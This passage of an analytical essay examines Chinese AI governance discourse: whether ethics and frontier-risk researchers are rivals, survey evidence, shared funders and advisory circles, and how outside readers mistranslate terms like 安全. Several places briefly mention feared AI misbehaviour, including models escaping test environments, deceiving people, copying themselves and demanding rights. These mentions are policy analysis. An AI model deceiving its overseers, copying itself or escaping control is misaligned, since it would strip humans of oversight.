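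The search should also cover frontier-risk researchers' dismissals of work on bias. These could appear in brief remarks rather than whole articles, for example a comment at a conference that fairness is a problem for public relations departments.

### What surveys show

CNN used opinion surveys to explain why the Chinese public stayed calm in September. The figures below come from Actualno's *Защо Китай не се притеснява от AI апокалипсис?*, a Bulgarian summary of CNN's report. The market research company Ipsos conducted its survey earlier in 2026.

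| Survey | What respondents reported | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | Finding products and services that use AI exciting | 83% | 33% |
| Morgan Stanley | Using AI at least once a week | 80% | 54% |
| Edelman | Trusting their own government to do what is right | 86% | 39% |

These differences are large, but they do not concern catastrophe or privacy. A person can find a chatbot exciting and also worry about who reads her conversations, and someone who uses AI every week has shared more data that could leak. Market researchers in China also tend to reach people who are younger, richer and more urban than the general population. The Edelman figure is especially hard to interpret, because some people in a one-party state will be cautious when a stranger asks what they think of the government.

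Trust in the government might affect both worries. A 22-year-old business student in Beijing told CNN that the government was "absolutely capable" of managing the risks of AI. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research company Omdia, said the Chinese public strongly believes the government will step in if something goes wrong, whereas Americans think big companies could escape accountability without whistleblowers. People who expect officials to stop a rogue model probably also expect them to punish a company that leaks personal data. If so, people who worry little about one would also worry little about the other. But this is a guess about why people answered as they did, and public support for Guo's case suggests that trust in the state doesn't stop people from objecting to facial recognition.

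To show whether worries about privacy and catastrophe go together, a survey has to ask the same people about both and publish the overlap. Suppose that out of 1,000 people, 600 are worried about privacy and 200 about a catastrophe. If the two worries were unrelated, about 120 people (60% of the 200) would have both. If 180 had both, the worries would go together. If only 60 did, concern about one would seem to come at the expense of the other, which is what the American critics of 2023 feared would happen to public attention. The two totals alone would not distinguish between these cases.

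Some respondents tick "worried" for everything, which makes any two worries look related. The survey should therefore include a few unrelated subjects, such as earthquakes or food prices, for comparison. It should not ask about "AI 安全", because respondents would understand the word in different senses. It should ask separately about privacy from companies and privacy from the state, though a polling firm in China might be unwilling to ask about the state.

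A survey of the public would provide little evidence about whether researchers form rival communities. The survey by Bo and colleagues doesn't help much either, since at most about ten of its respondents can have been in China. Jie Cai's remark that people in the industry dismiss loss of control is an impression from one person's circle. It is consistent with a January 2024 Sixth Tone report that Chinese AI safety research focused more on the models of the time than on the advanced ones expected later, but that report is now old and covered what researchers worked on rather than what they feared.

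The most useful survey questions for Chinese researchers would ask about funding for their colleagues' work. A survey could ask engineers who test models for deception whether research on discrimination deserves more funding, less or the same, and ask lawyers and sociologists the same question about research on loss of control. Anonymous answers of "less" would reveal a rivalry that nobody had been willing to express in print.

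## Why there is little public rivalry

There is no known Chinese counterpart to the reply that Gebru and her colleagues wrote to the pause letter in March 2023. Chinese researchers who study present harms and those who study frontier risk may have no quarrel, or they may have one that outsiders cannot see. For example, a sociologist who studies couriers may never think about superintelligence, or she may privately think it wastes professors' time but keep quiet because one of those professors reviews her grant applications. Her published work would look the same in both cases.

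There are six plausible explanations, and several could be true at once. There may be little rivalry at all if the two groups share a vocabulary, if the frontier-risk group is small, or if people mostly disagree about other things. If limits on speech are the reason, some rivalry may exist out of public view. A common advisory circle and common funders could have either effect, because they might lead people to agree or just give them reasons to be polite.

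### One word and one official frame

Researchers on both subjects can present their work as 安全, so neither group has to discredit the other to get officials' attention. The Third Plenum, for example, called for an "AI 安全 oversight system". According to Singer and colleagues, the official explanation of the decision mentioned risks to employment, privacy and the norms of international relations. A senior official in Jiangsu Province then wrote about the same goal in *People's Daily* and called for research on "frontier safety technology". A labour lawyer and an engineer who studies loss of control could both cite the plenum in funding applications.

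伦理 is nearly as broad a term as 安全. Jiang's University of Helsinki master's thesis, *Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics* (2025), reviews earlier work on the subject and lists "uncontrollability" among the concerns that Chinese academics raise in addition to those they share with Europeans.

If the shared word 安全 explains why there is little public rivalry, Chinese researchers would take sides more often when they write in English and have to choose between "safety", "security" and "ethics". Nobody seems to have tested this.

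People can also fight over a shared word, as Americans do when they argue about whose problems count as "safety". 安全 is loose enough to support opposite policies. *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) quotes Xi as saying that "failure to develop is the greatest source of insecurity" (不发展是最大的不安全), which makes 安全 an argument for faster growth. "Human control" is just as flexible, and a general, a philosopher and an engineer could all endorse the phrase while wanting different things. *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026) finds that in Chinese writing on military AI it means above all control led by the Party.

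The official frame therefore explains why a minister does not have to choose between 安全 and 伦理. It explains less about researchers, who can define these terms and disagree about them at length in their papers.

### One advisory circle led by the government

In *China's Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Development in an Emergent Community of Practice* (2022), Qiao-Franco and Zhu (not the Zhu who reviewed the 262 journal articles) studied how the people involved in China's AI ethics policy communicate and solve problems together. They treated these people as a "community of practice", a group whose members learn from one another by working on the same problems. They found a "relatively stable group" of officials, academics and companies, which the government actively cultivates and leads.

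Jiang's summary of the study adds some detail on how the circle works:

- The government influences who is in and who is out, especially in large national technology programmes.
- Companies have a growing part in setting technical standards.
- Academics supply expertise, through informal contacts as well as official procedures, but have no say in the final decision.
- The general public is absent.

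Members from outside the government have two reasons to stay. They get state resources and support, and Chinese companies that face challenges from Western competitors want officials and researchers on their side.

A professor in this circle who thinks a colleague's subject gets too much attention can make that case to officials. Qiao-Franco and van Beek describe research reports that officials commission (课题), and a channel (批示) through which prominent people can send recommendations directly to the ministries that draft the rules. A public attack would probably achieve less and might lose the professor an invitation. Gebru's group had no such channel into the companies and laboratories it criticised, so a public statement was the obvious choice.

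If this is why researchers rarely criticize each other in public, people outside the circle should criticize them more openly than people inside it do. The evidence is mixed. Lao Dongyan has argued publicly against subway operators and property managers, but not against scientists who warn about superintelligence.

The study provides only limited evidence about rivalry. It covers ethics policy, and it came out in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT and before most of the Chinese debate on frontier risk. It follows people who take part in policymaking, so it cannot show what those left out think of them. Its community-of-practice approach also focuses on shared learning, which makes it more likely to find cooperation than hostility. The participants' common vocabulary does not mean that they agree with foreign ethicists. In *A community-of-practice approach to understanding Chinese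 policymaking on AI ethics*, a talk on the same research, Qiao-Franco (2023) says that Chinese principles such as fairness and privacy resemble Western ones but rest on different philosophical assumptions.

Some newer evidence suggests that the circle now includes frontier-risk institutions. Qiao-Franco and van Beek describe a committee on AI 安全 governance under the CAC, with members from 58 organisations. Its founders include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Shanghai AI Laboratory, along with Alibaba Cloud and Huawei.

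But people in the same circle still compete. Qiao-Franco and van Beek call Chinese AI policymaking "highly contested", with academics, companies and ministries pressing their views. Digital Watch's *Study says China AI governance not purely state-driven* reports a similar conclusion by Xuechen Chen and Lu Xu, who argue that companies and social actors, as well as regulators, shape the safeguards. Being in the same circle probably moves disputes into meetings more than it prevents them.

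### Limits on speech and on independent groups

Gebru's institute, DAIR, is independent of governments and universities. Chinese university presidents are generally Party officials, according to Singer and colleagues, and research priorities stay in line with national objectives. A Chinese professor who wanted to found an institute to denounce the government's AI advisers would struggle to find a host for it.

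Zhu's review of Chinese journal articles on AI ethics is the best evidence that such limits affect what scholars write. Very few of the scholars used the word "freedom" (自由), even when they described people losing access to different opinions, and they discussed AI surveillance as a matter of privacy. They still wrote about these subjects, but in different words. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a report by MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, finds that genuine concern for AI ethics coexists with the state's use of AI for mass surveillance and ethnic profiling.

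If researchers are holding back, their complaints should appear where the risk is low, such as in anonymous surveys or in attacks on foreigners. Such attacks have happened. Liu Shaoshan, for example, criticised American industry insiders in September. He may think the same of some Chinese colleagues, but there is no evidence that he does.

The main objection to censorship as an explanation is that censors mostly protect the Party and the government, and a complaint that professors spend too much time on superintelligence threatens neither. Chinese people argue about AI in public despite what Mao and Shi-Kupfer call the party-state's control over the public sphere. Mao (2022), in *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, a summary of their joint study, reports that elites mostly wrote on WeChat, that ordinary users and IT workers wrote on the question-and-answer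 site Zhihu, and that opinions differed. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson find active debate about the ethics of military AI, a more sensitive subject than delivery couriers' deadlines.

Limits on speech better explain why the quarrel is not harsher. In 2023, some American critics complained that talk of extinction distracts people from the concentration of power. In China, the state holds much of that power, so a scholar who believed that warnings about runaway AI distract people from police use of facial recognition would have to criticise the police to say so.

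### The same funders

In the United States, the two sides have had different funders. Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, paid for much of the early work on AI safety, while the Ford and MacArthur foundations helped start DAIR, an AI ethics institute. Researchers on either side could attack the other without risking their income, and ethics researchers could also accuse the safety side of serving its rich donors.

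China has no well-known private donor for either side. Most researchers on both sides depend on the state, state-run universities, or companies. Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, for example, writes of the university's emphasis on "serving national strategies" and credits the Shanghai government with strong support. A researcher there who accused another group of serving its funder's interests would invite similar questions about her own funding.

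However, a common funder can also cause rivalry, because two groups that apply to the same office for the same money have more reason to compete than two groups with separate funders. Dependence on the same funders therefore explains why the groups are polite in public better than it explains an absence of rivalry. Any competition would show up in grant applications and reviewers' reports, which outsiders rarely see.

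Published grant lists could partly show whether the two concerns compete for funding. China's National Social Science Fund publishes the titles of the projects it supports, so someone could count how many each year concern algorithmic discrimination and how many concern loss of control. If one number grew while the other shrank and nobody complained, that would suggest that researchers either don't mind or keep their objections private. The lists would not include funding from companies.

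### A small and recent frontier-risk group

Chinese ethicists had little reason to fear that frontier risk would take their funding or their access to officials, and people seldom attack a group that is too small to take anything from them. Singer and colleagues trace Chinese worry about catastrophic AI risk to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. The subject first appeared prominently in policy in the 2021 ethical norms. By 2023 technical research on it had noticeably increased, including SALAD-Bench, a benchmark that partly tests whether a model would help with weapons or cyberattacks. Even in 2025, though, the leadership's immediate priority was economic growth.

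Some leading members of the frontier-risk group were also established figures in AI ethics. Zhu names Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Huang Tiejun among the influential scholars in Chinese AI ethics research, and all three have signed international warnings about advanced AI. An ethicist who denounced the group would be denouncing people who helped write China's AI ethics principles. American ethics researchers had no such ties to Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

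This explanation can be tested over time, which makes it more useful than some of the others. If there is little rivalry because the group is small, rivalry should grow as the group does. The group now has a national association and a large laboratory in Shanghai, and CAC officials have begun to warn about models that escape their test environments. The September 2026 warnings gave critics an opportunity to attack the group, but nobody quoted in the coverage did. That counts slightly against the explanation, though it may be too early to tell, since seven years passed in the United States between *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the pause letter. Younger Chinese researchers who join the field without having sat on an ethics committee may also feel less restraint.

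### Disagreement along other lines

Chinese experts and officials disagree mostly about issues other than safety versus ethics. The oldest argument is between development and control. Qiao-Franco and van Beek write that the science ministry and MIIT generally prefer looser rules and the CAC stricter ones, and that the balance shifts with events. Controls usually tighten after a public backlash against some use of AI and loosen in response to foreign competition. In April 2025 they expected the science ministry and MIIT to gain influence, because growth was weak and China seemed to be behind the United States. ISDP (2026), a research institute in Stockholm, describes a "dual ambition" in Beijing to speed up innovation while keeping political stability and Party control.

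Zhang Qiaochu (2025), in *Different fields, different appropriateness*, chose China as a "least-likely case" because one would not expect to find several views of proper AI governance within the state. Zhang found three, one each in security, technology and diplomacy. Each view depends on which issues are at stake in its field and who dominates that field, and people in the three fields compete to shape the national position.

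In an argument between development and control, researchers on discrimination and on loss of control are usually on the same side.

Philosophical disagreements do not follow the American division either. Zeng Yi told an interviewer that human-centred ethical principles were "somewhat short-sighted", partly because AI might one day become a moral agent. He proposed "harmonious symbiosis" between people and AI as a core value for UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. Zhu reports that several Asian and African expert groups and governments supported the proposal, but other foreign delegates would not accept the word "harmony", and the final text uses the phrase "peaceful, just and interconnected societies". Chinese frontier-risk researchers might disagree among themselves about symbiosis, because someone who fears superintelligence may not want to give it moral standing.

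Having other opponents does not always keep two groups from fighting. In 2023, American ethics and safety researchers both faced companies that wanted fewer rules, but they still fought each other. If other disputes explain the lack of public rivalry in China, those disputes must matter more to Chinese researchers than to Americans. That is plausible because Chinese ministries decide so much, but nobody has measured it.

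Competition between ministries could also create a public rivalry between ethics researchers and 安全 specialists. Ethics researchers may come to depend on MIIT, and 安全 specialists on the CAC. An early sign would be ethics researchers supporting MIIT's claim to oversee a new subject, such as AI companions, while 安全 specialists supported the CAC's claim.

### No quarrel, or one out of sight

Outsiders have failed to see Chinese debates before and assumed there were none. Nearly three years after China's 2017 AI plan, the British innovation foundation Nesta wrote that Westerners still wrongly believed China had no debate about AI ethics, though people were debating it in government consultations, company meetings, universities and online.

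The lack of a visible quarrel is stronger evidence that none exists if outsiders would probably have noticed one. Suppose the initial probability of a quarrel is 50%. If outsiders had an 80% chance of noticing a real quarrel by now, the fact that they haven't should lower that probability to about 17%. If they had only a 30% chance, it would fall only to about 41%.

These percentages are invented, and the real chance that a complaint gets published probably depends on its subject. Chinese scholars argue openly about whether an AI law would be premature and whether ethics should centre on human beings, so a mild complaint about research priorities would have a fair chance of being published, while a complaint that frontier-risk experts ignore state surveillance would have very little. Until somebody searches thoroughly in Chinese, it would be rash to put the chance for even the mild complaint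 as high as 80%.

Some kinds of evidence would look different in the two cases:

| Evidence | If there is no quarrel | If researchers are hiding one |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous survey on funding | Most want the other subject to keep its money or get more | Many want to cut it, though few write so under their own names |
| Posts that censors deleted | Posts about AI criticise companies or officials | Some criticise frontier-risk researchers or ethicists |
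| Interviews with former grant reviewers | They recall disputes about quality | They recall reviewers marking down the other subject |
| Private comments on draft rules | Each group asks for more on its own subject | Some ask officials to remove the other group's subject |
| Researchers who move abroad | They write about the other subject as before, or ignore it | They begin to criticise it soon after leaving |

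The deleted posts may be the easiest to get, since China Digital Times, a US website, republishes material that Chinese censors have removed. Evidence from researchers who move abroad would be the hardest to interpret, because someone who starts attacking AI safety in California may have formed that view there.

Interviews can uncover a rivalry. Singer and colleagues used dozens of them to describe the contest to become China's AI safety institute. But their study was about the institute's founding, so they had little reason to ask labour sociologists, for example, what they thought of the idea of an institute.

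## Mistakes outside readers make with Chinese sources

Most people outside China who want to know how Chinese researchers and officials think about AI read translated documents or quotations that others have collected. Both specialists and beginners have misread this material. Their mistakes can make two communities look like one, or a shared concern look like censorship.

### Choosing an English word

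At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping asked, "当算法参与决策，安全如何保障？" The official English text, Xi (2026), *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, translates 安全 as "security" ("How to ensure security when algorithm is part of decision making?"). *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a translation by Anthropic's model Claude that the newsletter Sinocism edited, uses "safety" ("When algorithms take part in decision-making, how is safety to be guaranteed?").

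A reader of the official version will probably think of spies, hackers and public order, and conclude that Xi sees algorithms mainly as a problem for the security services. A reader of the other version may think of hospital software that chooses the wrong treatment, or of a model that its makers cannot stop, and conclude that he shares the worries of American safety researchers. Both translations are correct, and Xi's Chinese listeners could understand 安全 in both senses.

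The official translators also altered Xi's formula that China gives equal weight to development and 安全 (发展和安全并重). In the official English, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", which sounds like a promise to put safety first.

Readers can check a conclusion drawn from a sentence containing 安全 by translating the word as both "safety" and "security". If the conclusion holds with "safety" but not with "security", the sentence alone cannot support it. DigiChina's translators used both words when they headed Article 5 of the first Model AI Law "Safety/Security Principles".

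The surrounding text can help clarify what 安全 means. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, notes that the Third Plenum's call for an AI 安全 oversight system appears in a subsection on public security governance, after food and drug safety and biological hazards, while AI-generated content comes up in a separate section. He concludes that the Party meant large-scale threats to public safety, not the politics of a chatbot's answers. This is a good argument about the plenum's sentence, but institutions that later used the phrase did not have to follow that meaning, and CAICT read it much more broadly.

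Translations of other words can also mislead readers. In the English contents page of TC260's framework 3.0, section 2.3 is "Secondary safety risks from AI" and section 3.3, on the countermeasures, is "Safeguards against derivative safety risks". Both Chinese headings use the same word, 衍生. An English reader could miss the measures against "secondary" risks, or take "secondary" to mean minor, although these risks include AI's possible escape from human control. A quick comparison with the same section numbers in the Chinese contents page shows that both headings refer to the same class of risks.

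The term 通用人工智能 can mislead more seriously. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 study of Chinese bodies that resemble the British and American AI safety institutes, explains that the term most literally means general-purpose AI but can also mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which often implies much more advanced systems. A city that promises to support 通用人工智能 may mean only chatbots.

### Knowing what kind of document it is

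Chinese texts on AI range from laws to proposals by individual professors, and they can look much alike in English translation. The table lists the main types in roughly descending order of legal weight.

| Type | Example | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Cybersecurity Law, with its 2026 article on AI | Binding; only the legislature can change it |
| Departmental rule | Interim measures on generative AI, 2023 | Binding; ministries can revise it quickly |
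| National standard | Chatbot standard, 2025 | Officially "recommended", but in practice companies need to meet it to file |
| Technical document | TC260's chatbot requirements, February 2024 | Less authority than a national standard |
| Think-tank report | CAICT's report of January 2026 | Advice |
| Scholars' draft | Model AI Law; Scholars' Draft | A proposal that the government need not answer |

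A document's legal rank does not reliably show how much influence it has. A Party decision such as the Third Plenum's is not a law, but ministries have to act on it. TC260's technical document ranked low, yet it set out the tests for launching a chatbot. Officials also enforce binding rules unevenly. In Colville's (2024) interview *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, Sheehan said that Chinese regulators tend to put a lot on paper and then enforce it selectively, and thought the CAC might do so with watermarks on AI-generated content.

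In the AGORA database, a confusing note on CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* says that the document "has been proposed, but is not yet enacted". Seven scholars proposed it, but a reader who missed the words "Scholars' Draft" would think it was a bill before the legislature.

Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected statements by officials and experts in the US and China for *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*. They quote TC260's sentence telling companies to be cautious about models that can deceive people or copy themselves and, in the same series, its list of content that violates socialist values. The two quotations look equally important, but companies had to test for the forbidden content and not for deception, and TC260 soon dropped the sentence on deception from its draft national standard. In their discussion,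 Wasil and Durgin also say that "experts have discussed" the forbidden content, which presents a requirement as an opinion. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* handles the same passage better, comparing it with the later draft and noting that a national standard carries more authority.

Before citing a passage, a reader should find out who issued the document, what happens to a company that ignores it, and whether there is a later version.

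### Collecting only the warnings

Wasil and Durgin began their Chinese search with the ambiguous term 通用人工智能 and moved on to others, such as 生存风险 (existential risk). They focused on statements that acknowledged extreme risks or other threats to safety and security, and prioritized officials and senior academics. They say that the search was not systematic and that they did not aim to describe the debate over how likely such risks are. This method made it almost certain that they would find concerned experts in both countries.

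Suppose 30 of 1,000 senior Chinese experts with views on AI have warned of catastrophe. A search for warnings will find some of those 30. If 600 had given warnings, the search might turn up the same handful of quotations, so a published list of them cannot show whether the true share is 3% or 60%.

The references for all four Chinese experts they quote by name lead to one English-language website, Concordia AI's Chinese Perspectives on AI Safety. The site naturally collects people who talk about frontier risk, so Concordia AI had already made a selection. MIRI's July 2026 memo cites the same site for Zeng Yi's remark that a superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants. A reader who met the remark in both places would still have only one source for it.

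Wasil and Durgin's first Chinese quotation comes from the 2021 paper that Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, wrote with Huang Tiejun and others. It warns that an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI keeps improving itself, would end in catastrophe by default. At the World AI Conference in July 2024, according to Sheehan, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility, while Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen argued for an urgent shift of research towards safety. Gao can consistently hold both views, but a collection of warnings would include only the first.

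MIRI set out to compile statements that show a Chinese desire to coordinate, and its omissions favour that conclusion. It quotes Xi on keeping AI under human control but leaves out his next sentence, in which he opposes stretching the concept of national security and putting one country's security above that of others. He was probably thinking of American export controls, and an American negotiator would need to know about this objection. MIRI also shortens another passage so that its only demand is to prevent loss of control. The Chinese text lists that demand last, after keeping AI on a beneficial course and judging precisely how far regulation should go.

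Most of the statements in the memo were meant at least partly for foreign audiences, and were made in settings such as Davos, the United Nations and a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders. Chinese researchers who accept such invitations usually speak English and already care about the subject. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* doubts that Zeng's Chinese AI Safety Network was a hub of work inside China, partly because its website existed only in English.

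One remedy is to check what the same person has said to a Chinese audience. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the July 2026 conference, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group notes that Xi had given AI safety substantive attention at a national science and technology conference a few days earlier. He was therefore not raising the subject only for foreign visitors.

### Finding convergence or censorship everywhere

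In January 2025 Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, compared China's December 2024 AI Safety Commitments with the Seoul commitments and found a "strong similarity". He described a "surprising consensus" among leading developers in both countries about the need for safeguards. In July 2025 Alex Colville of China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, called this "imagined convergence". Colville also criticised Singer's colleague Matt Sheehan for arguing that the Chinese idea of AI safety had begun to include international concerns about existential risk.

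Colville thought the companies probably understood 安全 in the pledge much as the CAC does in its chatbot standard. Ten of the 17 signatories had contributed to that standard, which had been in preparation since at least February 2024, so they knew about it when they signed. The standard puts violations of socialist values at the top of its list. Colville concluded that the pledge was a Party-led initiative "that puts political security first".

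Singer is right that the two sets of commitments resemble each other, and he also lists the differences, above all the missing red lines. His inference from similar texts to a consensus among developers is weaker. He thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese version, and if CAICT's drafters borrowed the wording, the resemblance is poor evidence of what the 17 companies believed.

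Colville is right that no company can legally launch a public chatbot in China without meeting the state's political tests, whatever it has signed. Foreign readers need to know this when they see a Chinese company promise "AI safety". But he infers too much from the overlap between signatories and contributors. Separate institutions wrote the two texts, and the pledge is mostly about ordinary engineering precautions. A company that took part in both was meeting two different demands that use the same word. Colville also stretches Singer's phrase "strong similarity", which described the commitments, not the thinking of two communities.

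Their positions are closer than the exchange suggests. In September 2024 Sheehan told Colville that the Party had mostly used 安全 to mean ideological security, political stability and control of content, and that a use closer to the Western one was emerging. That same month China Media Project wrote that AI safety "has moved rapidly up the Party's agenda". In October 2025 Sheehan and Singer called control of politically sensitive content the "core driver" of China's binding AI rules, described privacy, discrimination and labour as supplementary, and did not expect this to change. Colville accepted that some of the 31 risks match international standards and that scientists are right to seek dialogue about catastrophe.

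Events since then support Sheehan's claim about where official thinking is heading. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, writing in DigiChina's forum, calls Xi's reference to 失控 in July 2026 his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. She still finds it unclear whether Chinese leaders worry about alignment as foreign researchers understand it. She notes that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Also in July 2026, Sheehan (2026) argued for "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. The phrase suggests that each country would do its own work, a more modest idea than consensus.

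Either assumption can distort the reading of a single test. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* suggests that a CAICT benchmark that checks a model's output for "appeals for rights" might reflect concern about loss of control, presumably because an AI might demand rights for itself. Someone who expects censorship could take it for a check on whether the chatbot defends human rights. Another item, "anti-human inclinations", supports the first reading, but only the test questions would show which is right. FlagEval, the testing platform of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, openly combines the two concerns, checking both whether a model "maliciously slanders the CCP" and whether it produces material useful for cyberattacks. The safest method is to classify each item separately instead of giving the whole document one label.

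### Taking silence for agreement

The CAC and six other departments appeared to agree when they issued the interim measures on generative AI in July 2023. But Sheehan told Colville that other parts of the bureaucracy had pushed back against the draft because they did not want to sacrifice the AI industry to censorship, and that the CAC had weakened the text considerably. The final measures do not mention this dispute, so an outsider could have suspected it only by comparing them with the draft, and even then could not have told who had objected.

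Outside readers can also mistake a lack of public statements for a lack of concern. Sheehan said in the same interview that in about 2022 people in China sometimes discussed AI safety in private, although it was hardly present in mainstream policy or scientific debate. Anyone who searched only published texts that year would have missed these discussions. Similarly, most Chinese developers did not join the Seoul commitments, and readers could easily have taken this as refusal until many of those developers signed the pledge at home.

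For the same reasons, the lack of published attacks on Zeng Yi or Andrew Yao does not show that Chinese ethicists agree with them. An outsider can fairly report finding no attacks, but should say which names, platforms and years the search covered.
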